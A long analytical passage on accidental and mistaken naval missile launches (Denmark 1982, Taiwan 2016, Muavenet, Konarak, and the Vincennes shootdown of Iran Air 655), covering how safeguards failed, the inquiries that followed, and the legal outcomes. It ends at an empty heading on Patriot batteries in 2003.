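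The first safeguard was a launch key. According to the manuals, no missile could launch unless somebody turned this key in the control panel, and during the test it was in the captain's safe. The firing signal must therefore have reached the missile by a path that the key did not control. The test was supposed to be harmless, but it involved live missiles with their ignition cables attached. Olsen admitted that he might have ignored some blinking warning lights on the panel that should have made him stop. Supervision could add little, because Olsen had tested Harpoons hundreds of times and nobody aboard was better qualified to catch a mistake.

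Danish politicians argued for years about whether the cause was technical or human. The best evidence for a technical cause came from tests by the West German navy, which also used the missile. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984), the official record of a parliamentary debate, shows the opposition member Pelle Voigt quoting the German report: "Ignition of a non-preselected missile has been confirmed." This meant the system could fire a missile the operator had not selected. Voigt said this happened even when the testers followed every step in the manual.

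The defence minister, Hans Engell, replied that "design fault" was a mistranslation of the German phrase for the problem, which meant a weak point in the design. He did not dispute the test result but refused to discuss the technical cause while a court was hearing the case. According to Voigt, he had also disclosed a defective fuse and a defective circuit board in Peder Skram's system, in a written answer two weeks earlier. Voigt doubted that anyone who had examined the ship would confirm this.

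Olsen's guilt depended on which account was right, but in either case the key had not prevented the launch. If Olsen did skip a step, then that mistake could launch a missile even with the key locked in a safe. Safety therefore depended on following the test procedure, although according to the manual the key made a launch impossible.

### Who answered for the Danish launch

The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, and the US Navy already knew of a similar accident. On 14 July 1981, the American destroyer USS Coontz launched a Harpoon in the Caribbean during an almost identical test. The missile disappeared over the horizon, and nobody reported any damage. According to Balsved, the US Navy blamed the launch on human error, and McDonnell Douglas warned the US Navy that a missile could launch if crews did not follow the manual exactly. The Danish navy did not hear about the accident and left its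 procedures unchanged.

The official explanation changed within days. On 7 September the navy's judge advocate told Olsen that technical failures had caused the launch and that he was not responsible. Voigt told parliament that naval experts had drafted a press release that day ruling out an operating error, and that the defence command had stopped it. On 15 September the minister announced that human error had caused the launch. Ten days later The Press' *Missile ‘error’* (1982) reported a defence spokesman's more cautious view that human error was probably to blame.

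Voigt accused the ministry of sacrificing an officer to protect an arms manufacturer. He said representatives of McDonnell Douglas and the US Navy had come to Denmark that week, worried about losing a Harpoon sale to Greece. The timing fits, but Voigt was a political opponent of the government and produced no document in the debate that showed pressure. Knud Damgaard, a Social Democrat, shared some of Voigt's doubts, although he said his party could not support the motion under debate, which called for suspect missiles to be removed from Europe. He said it had become very hard to find anyone with technical knowledge who thought Olsen guilty.

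A court of inquiry reported in October 1983 and blamed Olsen alone, for superficial work and for ignoring the panel's warnings. Criticism of its report, much of it based on research by three journalists, led the government to set up a second inquiry. In July 1984 the second inquiry also held Olsen responsible, although Balsved writes that it reduced the charges to almost nothing. It found that too much time had passed to prosecute anyone else.

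The evidence that a court convicted Olsen of negligence is weak, although later accounts often say that one did. The two inquiries were not criminal trials. A separate case was before the Copenhagen City Court in March 1984. That month, a member of parliament said that Olsen's heart trouble had delayed the case and that a fine was now being discussed. Balsved writes that Olsen accepted the charge, but doesn't report a City Court verdict or an appeal.

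The Danish government also took legal action against McDonnell Douglas in the United States. The company settled for the same amount that Denmark had paid the cottage owners. A settlement does not prove fault, but this one is hard to reconcile with the finding that a single officer was to blame.

Another Danish Harpoon malfunctioned in April 2024, during a mandatory test aboard the frigate Niels Juel in harbour at Korsør. The missile's booster, the rocket that lifts it off the ship, became active and the crew could not switch it off, according to TWZ's *Harpoon Missile Malfunction On Danish Frigate Closes Part Of Baltic Strait*. The armed forces warned that the missile might fly several kilometres but would not explode, the NZ Herald reported. Nobody has publicly linked this fault to the one in 1982. The day before the armed forces announced the fault, Denmark had dismissed its chief of defence,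 the country's most senior officer, for failing to report known technical problems on another frigate, according to Defensemirror.com's *After Danish Warship Malfunctions in Red Sea, Another Faces Risk* (2024).

### Chin Chiang, 1 July 2016

The Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang was docked at Zuoying naval base in Kaohsiung, preparing for a combat-readiness assessment that included a simulated missile attack. It carried four Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missiles. One of them launched at 8:15, 15 minutes before the examiners were due.

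The best account of the 2016 launch is the Control Yuan's *彈劾案文*, a bill of impeachment from the state body that investigates Taiwanese officials. It describes a safety connector, a plug that completes a missile's firing circuit. The manual and a notice on the console prohibited crews from attaching one during tests unless they were certain they would launch. For practice, the crew could put a test set in a missile's place and go through a launch on the console without firing anything.

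Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu, who ran the ship's fire control, believed the examiners wanted to see the whole system ready, including the live missiles. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun operated the console. The table lists the safeguards in the order the crew got past them.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Locked storage | Keeps the connectors out of reach until an officer approves their use | The captain took out all five without logging it, and the weapons officer, Lieutenant Hsu Po-wei, handed over four |
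| Ban on connecting live missiles | Leaves a gap in the firing circuit | On Chen's orders, a sailor attached all four connectors. The sailor removed them during a repair, but Kao found them and put them back |
| Test sets | Take the place of live missiles | The ship had only two, so two live missiles were also in the circuit |
| Training mode | Simulates a launch | Chen chose combat mode to test the circuits and did not switch back |
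| Status display | Shows which missiles are live | It showed missile 3 as live and ready to launch, but Kao did not notice |
| Separate launch and confirm keys | Guard against a single slip | Kao pressed both as part of the practice |
| Supervision | Provides a second person to catch mistakes | Chen left Kao alone for five to seven minutes, and the captain was at a meeting ashore |

Kao pressed "cancel", but the missile had already launched. It flew about 75 km in roughly two minutes towards the Penghu islands, in the strait between Taiwan and China. There, according to Liberty Times Net, it searched for a target by itself and went through a fishing boat, the Hsiang Li Sheng. It killed the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injured his son and two migrant workers. The missile did not explode and stayed on Taiwan's side of the strait, but the Control Yuan noted that the launch could have set off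 a crisis with China.

The launch was a fault rather than a human decision based on a false picture, even though a person pressed the keys. It was a mistake made during a drill. Kao had not mistaken the boat for an enemy, and did not know that it was there or that a missile was about to launch. The missile then selected the boat as it was designed to do, so the victims were people whom no one aboard the warship had seen on a display.

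The console's design made the mistake easier. It restarted in whichever mode was last used, including combat mode, and crews used the same launch keys for training and combat. If training had used a separate panel, or if the console had always started in training mode, Kao would not have had to notice which mode it was in.

The crew had also been breaking the rule for years. Chen testified that the ship had connected live missiles at three successive annual inspections, and a sister ship had done the same. Men from both ships said the examiner had never corrected them. He denied this, but the Control Yuan believed the sister ship's crew, who had no part in the accident and were admitting that they had broken the rule themselves. After three years, the crew were probably used to seeing the word "live" on the display on inspection day.

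Chin Chiang should not have been taking the assessment, because its captain had been in command for less than the required three months. A planner at fleet headquarters noticed this and removed the ship from the list, but a clerical error put it back on the version headquarters sent out.

### Verdicts and discipline in Taiwan

In September 2017 the Kaohsiung District Court convicted three crew members of causing death by negligence. Chen received two years in prison, Kao 18 months and Hsu 14 months. Liberty Times Net reported that the judge punished Chen more heavily than Kao, who fired the missile, because the judge found Chen more negligent and because Chen, unlike Kao, refused to admit any wrongdoing. The court held that Hsu should have known that only two missiles had test sets and that the test needed only two connectors.

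The High Court's Kaohsiung branch reviewed all three sentences on appeal in June 2018. It upheld two and reduced Chen's to 21 months, according to Focus Taiwan's *Officer receives reduced sentence in accidental missile launch appeal* (2018).

The state paid Huang's family more than NT$30 million, about US$1 million, and the family reached a settlement with the defence ministry. The state paid before the verdicts, so the family did not have to wait for a court to decide which sailor was most at fault.

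The most senior person convicted of a crime was a junior lieutenant. In July 2017 the Control Yuan voted against impeaching more senior people, but it voted again in February 2018 and impeached nine. They included the ship's captain and executive officer, the rear admiral who had commanded its fleet, the head of operations at fleet headquarters, the examiner and two successive heads of the assessment centre. By then the rear admiral was running the combat systems office at navy headquarters. The charges ranged from poor supervision to a scoring sheet that cited a manual on communications damage and left out the missile's safety rules. The Control Yuan can only accuse, so it sent the nine to a separate commission for discipline.

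Taiwan's inquiry asked who had taught the crew that live missiles belonged in the circuit and who had let the ship take the assessment, and it identified people at each level. The Danish inquiries could similarly have asked why a warning about the 1981 launch never reached Olsen, but they went no further than the one man at the panel.

### Muavenet and Konarak: launches that a crew intended

Two deadlier exercise accidents had a different cause. Shortly after midnight on 2 October 1992, during a NATO exercise in the Aegean, officers on the aircraft carrier USS Saratoga woke the crew of its Sea Sparrow missiles and told them to attack the Turkish destroyer Muavenet. The officers meant a simulated attack, but some of the missile crew did not know that. The operator used the phrase "arm and tune", which the crew understood to mean preparing live missiles. The officers did not recognise the phrase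 and ignored two requests to clarify whether this was an exercise. Two missiles hit Muavenet, killing five people and injuring 22.

The sailors at the consoles deliberately fired at the ship they had been told to attack, but they had misunderstood the order. The launch was also unintended, because the officers had wanted only a simulation. The navy did not punish the sailors who fired, but it gave the captain, four other officers and three enlisted men non-judicial punishments that effectively ended their naval careers. The United States gave Turkey a replacement frigate, but American courts refused to hear claims by Muavenet's crew, reasoning that judges should not second-guess military and foreign policy decisions.

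On 10 May 2020 the Iranian frigate Jamaran fired an anti-ship missile during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. It hit the support vessel Konarak, which had been putting out practice targets and had reportedly not moved far enough away. Nineteen sailors died and 15 were injured. Someone decided to fire the missile, apparently in the false belief that Konarak was clear. It is less certain why the missile hit Konarak. It may have automatically locked on to the largest object in the area, or somebody may have entered the wrong target.

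Clearer communication could have prevented the launches from Saratoga and Jamaran. An answer to either of the questions from Saratoga's missile crew would have stopped the first, and a check on Konarak's position before Jamaran fired would have stopped the second. Communication could not have helped on Peder Skram, where nobody was planning to fire.

### Why human approval did not protect Lumsås

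A rule that a human must approve each shot works through the firing circuit. The Harpoon's designers intended something like this:

*launch = key turned AND missile selected AND fire command given*

With the key in the safe, the first condition is false and nothing can launch. The accident showed that the circuit actually behaved more like this:

*launch = (key turned AND missile selected AND fire command given) OR stray signal*

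Human approval controls only launches that go through the firing procedure. Even if a navy required the captain's consent and then the admiral's, with a second key for each, a stray signal would still launch the missile. Peder Skram already had a human in the loop in the strictest sense, since the captain controlled the only key.

Years of safe tests could not have ruled out such a path. If a crew runs *n* tests without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 uneventful tests, the risk could still be as high as 1 in 100 per test. One member of the Danish parliament argued that two accidental launches were a tiny fraction of all Harpoon tests. He was probably right, but an accidental launch had still sent a warhead into an area of holiday cottages.

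A physical gap close to the missile gives better protection, because every signal, intended or not, has to pass that point. According to Folketingstidende, the Danish navy created such a gap on the evening of the accident by removing the ignition cables from all its Harpoons, and by the end of 1982 it had fitted a locked cover over each socket. It also issued a rewritten manual in 1983. The American Fire Inhibit Switch, the key that disables a ship's vertical launchers, gives similar protection only if no signal can bypass it.

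Chin Chiang's connectors created the same kind of gap, and they would have prevented the launch if the crew had left them in the store. Kao gave the human approval twice, by pressing the launch key and the confirm key. A rule requiring the captain's permission to fire would have made no difference, because Kao did not think he was firing. A key kept by the captain might have prevented the launch, unless he had handed it over for the inspection as he did the connectors.

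The number of safeguards is also a poor guide to safety, because safeguards can fail together, as sensors with a shared faulty input can. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 inspections would all fail together once in a million. If one mistaken belief defeats all three once in 1,000 inspections, the combined risk is about 1 in 1,000, and a fourth safeguard defeated by the same belief would leave it about the same. On Chin Chiang, the belief that a ready ship needs live missiles in the circuit led to a sailor being given four connectors, to the connectors being attached to the missiles, and to a warning on the display seeming ordinary.

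Albrechtsen, a Left Socialist member and one of the two who had proposed the 1984 motion, raised the main objection to the Danish solution of unplugging the missiles. In a crisis the navy would plug the cables back in, and the weak point would return just when an accidental launch could start a war. Engell nodded when Albrechtsen first put this to him but never answered it from the rostrum. Because unplugging the missiles reduces the risk only in peacetime, the circuit itself would have to be changed to reduce it in a crisis.

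Unplugging also suits anti-ship missiles better than last-resort guns. A navy usually chooses when to use an anti-ship missile, so it can spare a few minutes to unlock covers and attach cables. But a ship may have only 27 seconds between detecting a fast missile and being hit, so its last-resort gun has to stay plugged in and the crew have to rely on the circuit being sound.

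## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The aircraft was an Airbus A300 on a scheduled half-hour flight from Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, to Dubai. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed. The captain, Will Rogers III, decided to fire because his crew had told him that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, descending and gaining speed as it approached.

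Rogers, not Aegis, made the decision to fire, based on a false picture of the situation. The launch was precautionary because the aircraft had not attacked. According to the US military's inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), the missile system supervisor asked for confirmation of the order and then pressed a button to authorise firing, and Rogers turned the firing key. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to hold fire. The other was out of order.

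### A gun battle and a seven-minute flight

In 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf to protect them from Iran. On 18 April 1988, during a day of fighting between American and Iranian forces, Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas. USS Wainwright damaged one with missiles after it ignored the ship's warnings and kept approaching. Iran later moved F-14s to the same airfield, which airliners also used. American commanders told their ships to expect trouble around the 4 July weekend.

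On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from Vincennes. Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery closed in on the boats and opened fire at 10:13, Iranian time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and the control tower did not warn its pilots about the fighting. At 10:20 a round jammed in one of Vincennes's two main guns. The tactical action officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre.

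Rogers kept his own display focused on the boats, which he considered the more immediate danger. He relied on spoken reports about the aircraft, mainly from the air defence officer beside him. Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

The table sets what Aegis recorded against what the crew did and believed. Distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

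| Time | Recorded distance and height | What the crew did or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable. |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code linked with F-14s. Another sailor tags the track "F-14" on the large display. |
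| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells the regional commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire. The crew point a fire control radar at the aircraft. |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of falling height begin shortly afterwards. |
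| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Vincennes launches two missiles. |

The missiles hit the aircraft 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet. At about the same time, the pilot was making a routine position report to air traffic controllers.

The evidence that the airliner was climbing is very strong. The ship's radar measured its height, the aircraft's IFF replies reported it separately, and both showed a steady climb until the end. Sailors aboard the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also saw it climb. Yet several people on Vincennes told investigators that it had been at 7,000 to 8,000 feet and descending when they fired. One remembered 7,800 feet and said he could not get the figure out of his mind. Fogarty traced it to a reading recorded 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

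An automatic system might have spared the aircraft, depending on its rule. Flight 655 was flying at about 195 metres per second and at almost 4,000 metres when Vincennes fired, so it would have met neither the speed nor the height condition in the simplified cruise-missile rule given earlier. Under a broader rule to engage any unidentified aircraft within 20 miles that was heading for the ship, the system would have shot it down about a minute and a half before Rogers did. The software would also have used the label "assumed enemy", which a person had entered.

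### The IFF reply and the changed track number

Military and civilian aircraft both use IFF Mode III, while Mode II is for military aircraft. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 throughout, but the identification supervisor reported Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence had associated with Iranian F-14s.

The supervisor probably saw a Mode II code, but from another aircraft. He had selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the area where his IFF set was picking up replies stayed over Bandar Abbas, because operators had to move it by hand. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied. Its signal would not normally have travelled so far, but layers of air over the sea were trapping radio waves that day and carrying them past the horizon. The main Aegis computer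 never attached a Mode II reply to the airliner's track.

Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships, over a radio data link, as track 4474, but the track number changed to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. At 10:22 an operator on Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds. By then that number belonged to a different aircraft, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. It was 110 miles to the south-east, toward the Gulf of Oman, where the carrier USS Forrestal was launching aircraft.

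Anyone who asked for 4474 in those last minutes would have received another aircraft's data. Vincennes later reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, although Aegis had recorded about 380. The reported speed is close to the other aircraft's 448 knots, which suggests that somebody mixed up the two tracks. But this could be a coincidence, and the other aircraft's height of 11,900 feet does not match the height that the crew reported. Fogarty found that the data link had never given two aircraft the same number at once, and ruled out a link error, but a person could still have used the old number. The recordings do not show whether this happened, because investigators could not extract what Rogers, his air defence officer and the tactical action officer had called up on their own displays.

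### The unanswered warnings

Rogers treated the aircraft's silence as a sign of hostility, but its pilots had little chance of knowing that anyone was calling them. According to UPI (1988), a separate inquiry by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, counted seven warnings on a military distress frequency, which the Airbus had no equipment to receive, and four on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty's summary lists five on the military frequency and four on the civilian one.

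Iran Air had told its crews to monitor the civilian frequency over the Gulf. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening, because they were busy climbing and talking to two sets of controllers. ICAO's inquiry found that they might have heard the warnings without realising which aircraft the ships meant. Vincennes addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft and gave a course, a speed and sometimes a position, which each pilot in the area would have had to compare with his own. On the military frequency it addressed an "Iranian F-14".

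ICAO found that only one challenge specifically identified Flight 655, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body’s Ruling on Airbus Downing*. This was probably the call from Sides at 10:23, which gave the aircraft's IFF code less than a minute before the launch. ICAO also found that Vincennes had no way to hear the airliner's conversation with controllers, which might have identified the plane. Snopes, a fact-checking site, notes that the crew did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where a civilian pilot was most likely to answer.

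*Excerpts From Report of ICAO Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989) describes the pilots as properly qualified and gives no indication that they were unfit to fly. This makes neglect by the flight crew, another possible explanation for the silence, less likely.

### Stress and expectation

Fogarty asked a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed so much from the recordings. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening unconsciously change new information to fit that belief. This matches the conduct of the petty officer who coordinated tactical information. He was convinced that the aircraft was an F-14 and repeatedly announced, eventually shouting, that it was descending. His own console should have shown that it was climbing.

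The diagnosis is plausible but hard to test, and the two specialists arrived after the formal hearings had closed. Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the petty officer may have called out only the distance, which others took for height, or swapped the two figures. The distance in miles and the height in thousands of feet were similar numbers then, and only the distance was falling. The petty officer later recalled the aircraft at 10,000 feet and 10 miles, when it was near 13,000 feet, an error that a swap would explain as well as stress does.

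The original F-14 report came from a real signal that an operator attributed to the wrong aircraft, and neither explanation accounts for that mistake. Stress better explains why so few people questioned the identification afterwards.

The crew's organisation also made a check less likely. Rogers had moved the main air defence role to the officer beside him, who also had to report by radio on both the air and surface fights. An inexperienced officer had taken over the ordinary air defence console. According to Fogarty, the petty officer saw this officer as a weak leader and took charge himself. The internal voice circuit was so crowded that people struggled to pass information and had to switch to another circuit.

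### The displays

The large screens in front of Rogers could show an aircraft's course and speed, but not its height. To find out whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller display, remember it and check the display again. The airliner was climbing at about 30 feet per second, so readings ten seconds apart would have differed by roughly 300 feet. The large screens also showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. Flight 655 was inside the corridor, but Rogers found it suspicious that the aircraft was 3 to 4 miles from the centre.

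Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's report and wrote that Aegis had performed as designed. He still recommended more work on its displays, including a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty asked the navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen and making the IFF set's questioning area follow the selected aircraft. The IFF change would probably have prevented the mistaken report that the airliner was an F-14.

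Better displays might not have stopped the petty officer from misreporting the height, since the correct number was already in front of him, but they would have given everyone else a better chance of noticing the error. The air defence officer also had the number on his console, but told investigators that he had trusted his colleagues and had no reason to doubt them. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported in 1988, from leaked findings, that blame had fallen on the operators and not on Aegis. This separates the operators from the system too sharply, because a display that makes people do arithmetic during a gun battle contributes to their mistakes.

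### An aggressive captain

Some analysts blamed Rogers's overly aggressive attitude, according to doc.surf's *Iran Air Flight 655*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The best evidence for this view comes from the fight with the boats. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American diplomatic history organisation, describes the cruiser as pursuing gunboats in Iranian territorial waters. Before allowing Rogers to open fire, his commander asked him to check that the boats were not leaving, and Rogers answered that they were approaching. He told investigators that he had been ready to break off until they turned towards his ships.

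The captain was more restrained with the aircraft. He asked his regional commander to agree to the shot, and the commander told him to warn the aircraft first. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, and his air defence officer urged him to do so, but he waited until it was about 10 miles away because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. A captain eager to shoot would probably have fired at 20 miles. Any aggressiveness on his part better explains why Vincennes was in a gun battle than why it fired at the airliner.

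### The ship's position

By the end of the chase, Vincennes was 1 mile from the centre line of the airliner's route and less than 50 miles from the airport at Bandar Abbas. Any aircraft leaving there for Dubai would have flown almost straight at the ship. It would also have been low and still gaining speed after take-off, and it would have come from an airfield that fighters used. Fogarty lists the aircraft's approach, origin, low height and increasing speed among the reasons for firing. With the ship in that position, none of the four was good evidence for distinguishing an attacker from an airliner.

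The ship's position also left the crew less time for checks. Crowe acknowledged that operating close to an airfield could severely reduce the advantages of Aegis's long-range radar, but he blamed geography rather than the system. That is fair to the engineers, but the navy had sent the ship there, and Rogers chose to follow the boats.

The crew of Vincennes said in radio warnings that the ship was operating in international waters. US government lawyers later told the International Court of Justice that the ship had been in Iranian waters. Iran told the court that the airliner had also been in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters.

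Two sailors on Sides identified the aircraft as an airliner on a regular run, although the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. The captain of Sides heard that it was an F-14 but decided that it posed no threat, because its path would not bring it close to his ship, no fighter's radar was transmitting, and he doubted that F-14s could do much against ships. Unlike Vincennes, Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying towards it. This suggests that the available data were good enough to judge the aircraft correctly, but it does not show that the crew of Sides would have done so in Vincennes's position.

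### USS Stark and the cost of waiting

After the attack on USS Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf. Commanders stressed that captains did not have to be shot at before they responded. The United States also warned airlines that aircraft could be at risk if they failed to answer its ships. Stark's officers had waited while an aircraft approached, so a captain in Rogers's position knew that waiting could be dangerous.

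Fogarty names the attack on USS Stark among the factors behind the decision. It is not among the released reasons that Rogers himself recalled, but a censor blacked out one item on his list. The attack probably made Rogers less willing to let the aircraft come within range of his ship, but it did not make him fire at the first opportunity.

How long Rogers could have waited depends on which weapons the supposed F-14 might have carried. American intelligence had told the crew that an F-14 would have to come within 2 miles to drop bombs, and there was no record of one attacking a ship that way. At 380 knots, the aircraft would have needed 76 seconds to get from 10 miles to 2. But Rogers also believed that F-14s could carry Maverick missiles, which have a range of up to 13 miles, and his own missiles could not hit a target that was too close. He could probably have waited well under a minute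 longer, though that would still have given someone time to read the aircraft's altitude twice.

The Vincennes crew's recent experience made a military aircraft seem likely. Of the 150 challenges that US ships in the Gulf issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But more than 1,700 airliners passed through the area in a single week that July. Ships seldom needed to challenge them, so the record of challenges was a poor guide to how common airliners were.

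The record also gave little reason to expect an attack. Fogarty dates the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship to 2 February, so none of those 125 challenges had involved one. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for missile tests, the chance that an Iranian military aircraft would attack after being challenged was probably below 2.4%. The gun battle must have raised that chance, but nobody could have calculated by how much.

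The F-14 label mattered more than Crowe allowed. He argued that without it the track would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. The earlier cost formula gives a different answer. Let *p* again be the probability of an attack, and *a* the probability that the aircraft is an airliner. If a missed attack kills 37 people, as on Stark, an airliner carries 290 and a harmless fighter carries two, firing saves lives on average when

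*37p > 290a + 2(1 − p − a)*

If the captain is certain that the aircraft is a fighter, *a* is zero and he should fire when *p* is above about 5%. If there is a 10% chance that it is an airliner, he should fire only when *p* is above 79%. Labelling the aircraft a fighter therefore removed most of the reason to wait. The officer who called out that it might be a commercial flight had given Rogers grounds to use the higher threshold.

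The senior officers who reviewed the evidence disagreed about how much the false reports affected the decision to fire. Crowe thought the report that the aircraft was descending probably did not determine the decision. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from Aegis. Crist and Fogarty have the stronger case, because an aircraft climbing steadily away from an airport looks much less like an attacker than a descending one.

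### Self-defence, discipline and medals

At 10:49 Vincennes reported it had shot down an F-14. Crowe's first public account repeated several of the crew's errors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft had been diving, travelling at more than 500 miles per hour and flying outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report contradicted all three statements.

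The United States nevertheless maintained that Rogers had acted in self-defence. Fogarty found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement and acted prudently on the information he had. Fogarty also wrote that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle. Crowe went further and held Iran mainly responsible, arguing that its gunboats had started the fight.

The inquiry recommended no punishment, but Crist sent the air defence officer a letter of censure for passing on the height reports without checking them. Crowe recommended withdrawing the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed. Carlucci also announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Some of the crew later received medals, as Snopes reports, and the United States never formally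 apologised.

After the letter was withdrawn, nobody had even a private reprimand, whereas Stark's captain had lost his command. An officer comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that waiting too long was riskier for a career than firing too soon.

### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran first asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States, recognise the shootdown as an international crime and call for compensation. In March 1989 the council deplored the "accidental destruction" of the aircraft, which followed "errors in identification", but did not condemn anyone. ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) reproduces this response. Iran's representative said the decision would only lead to more such violence. ICAO's safety recommendations led to its *Manual Concerning Safety Measures Relating to Military Activities*, which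 advises states on protecting airliners from military operations.

On 17 May 1989 Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) recounts that Iran initially relied on two aviation treaties. In August 1994 the two governments told the court that they were negotiating and asked it to postpone the hearings. They signed a settlement on 9 February 1996. The International Court of Justice's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records that the court removed the case from its list on 22 February, so it never ruled on whether shooting down the aircraft was lawful.

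The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* sets aside $61.8 million of this for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 each. That is roughly a third of what Iraq had paid for each sailor killed on Stark. The other $70 million settled separate financial disputes. These involved money left in an account of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which handles claims between the two countries in The Hague, and funds from a Philadelphia bank (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1996).

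The agreement repeats that the United States had expressed "deep regret" but does not admit fault, and it states that it sets no legal precedent. The US government had also avoided admitting fault earlier, when it offered the families what the Department of Justice called *ex gratia* payments, which a government makes without accepting that it owes them. Iran obtained compensation but not the finding of wrongdoing it had sought.

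### Koohi v. United States

Victims' families also sued in American courts. In *Nejad v. United States*, Judge Tashima of the federal district court in California considered a claim by relatives of four passengers against the government and 12 defence contractors. A federal appeals court made the more important ruling in 1992, in a case brought by relatives of other victims. They argued that the navy had operated Vincennes negligently and that design defects in Aegis had contributed to the crew's mistake.

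In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), Judge Stephen Reinhardt rejected the government's argument that courts could not hear such a case. He wrote that judges had reviewed military decisions before and that awarding money would not require them to direct operations. The claim against the government still failed because of sovereign immunity, under which people can sue the United States only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many negligence claims but excludes those arising from combat "during time of war".

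The court held that the exception applied even though Congress had not declared war on Iran, because the United States had deliberately engaged in a series of significant battles with Iranian forces. It read the same exception into the Public Vessels Act, which covers claims involving government ships but does not mention combat.

Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted the exception. First, fear of lawsuits might make sailors too cautious in battle. Second, war harms countless innocent people, so compensating only the victims of American negligence would make little sense. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for acts meant to save their own lives. The last two reasons apply to almost any wartime mistake. The first is weaker here, because nothing in Fogarty's report suggests that Vincennes's crew were too cautious, and checking the aircraft's height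 would have taken only seconds.

The court said the government would have been immune even if the crew had shot down a civilian aircraft deliberately, as long as they were pursuing a military aim or defending lives or property. Immunity also did not depend on who had started the fight or whether Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

The court also barred the claim against the manufacturers, although they could not claim sovereign immunity. It reasoned that neither the government nor its suppliers owe a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would create the duty that the exception was meant to prevent. The court added that its reasoning about the manufacturers would have been different if the crew had known that the aircraft was civilian, but the families would still have had no negligence claim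 against the manufacturers.

This argument depends partly on the airliner having "failed to communicate its civilian status". Flight 655 sent its assigned IFF code throughout, although military aircraft could use the same mode. The argument also treats the passengers as targets, whereas their families complained that faulty equipment had helped to make them targets.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed with the result but would have held that courts should not judge how the country fights. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1993, as a later US Department of Justice brief notes.

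The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* gave contractors another defence. It can protect a company if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the equipment met them, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors*. This defence depends on how the company built the product rather than on how the military used it, which was the issue in *Koohi*. Courts have since disagreed about how far the combat exception protects contractors.

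The court dismissed the *Koohi* claims on legal grounds, so there was no trial on whether the Aegis displays were defective. The manufacturers did not have to defend leaving altitude off the large screens, or an IFF set that kept interrogating an airfield after the selected aircraft had left it.

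## Patriot batteries in the Iraq war, 2003

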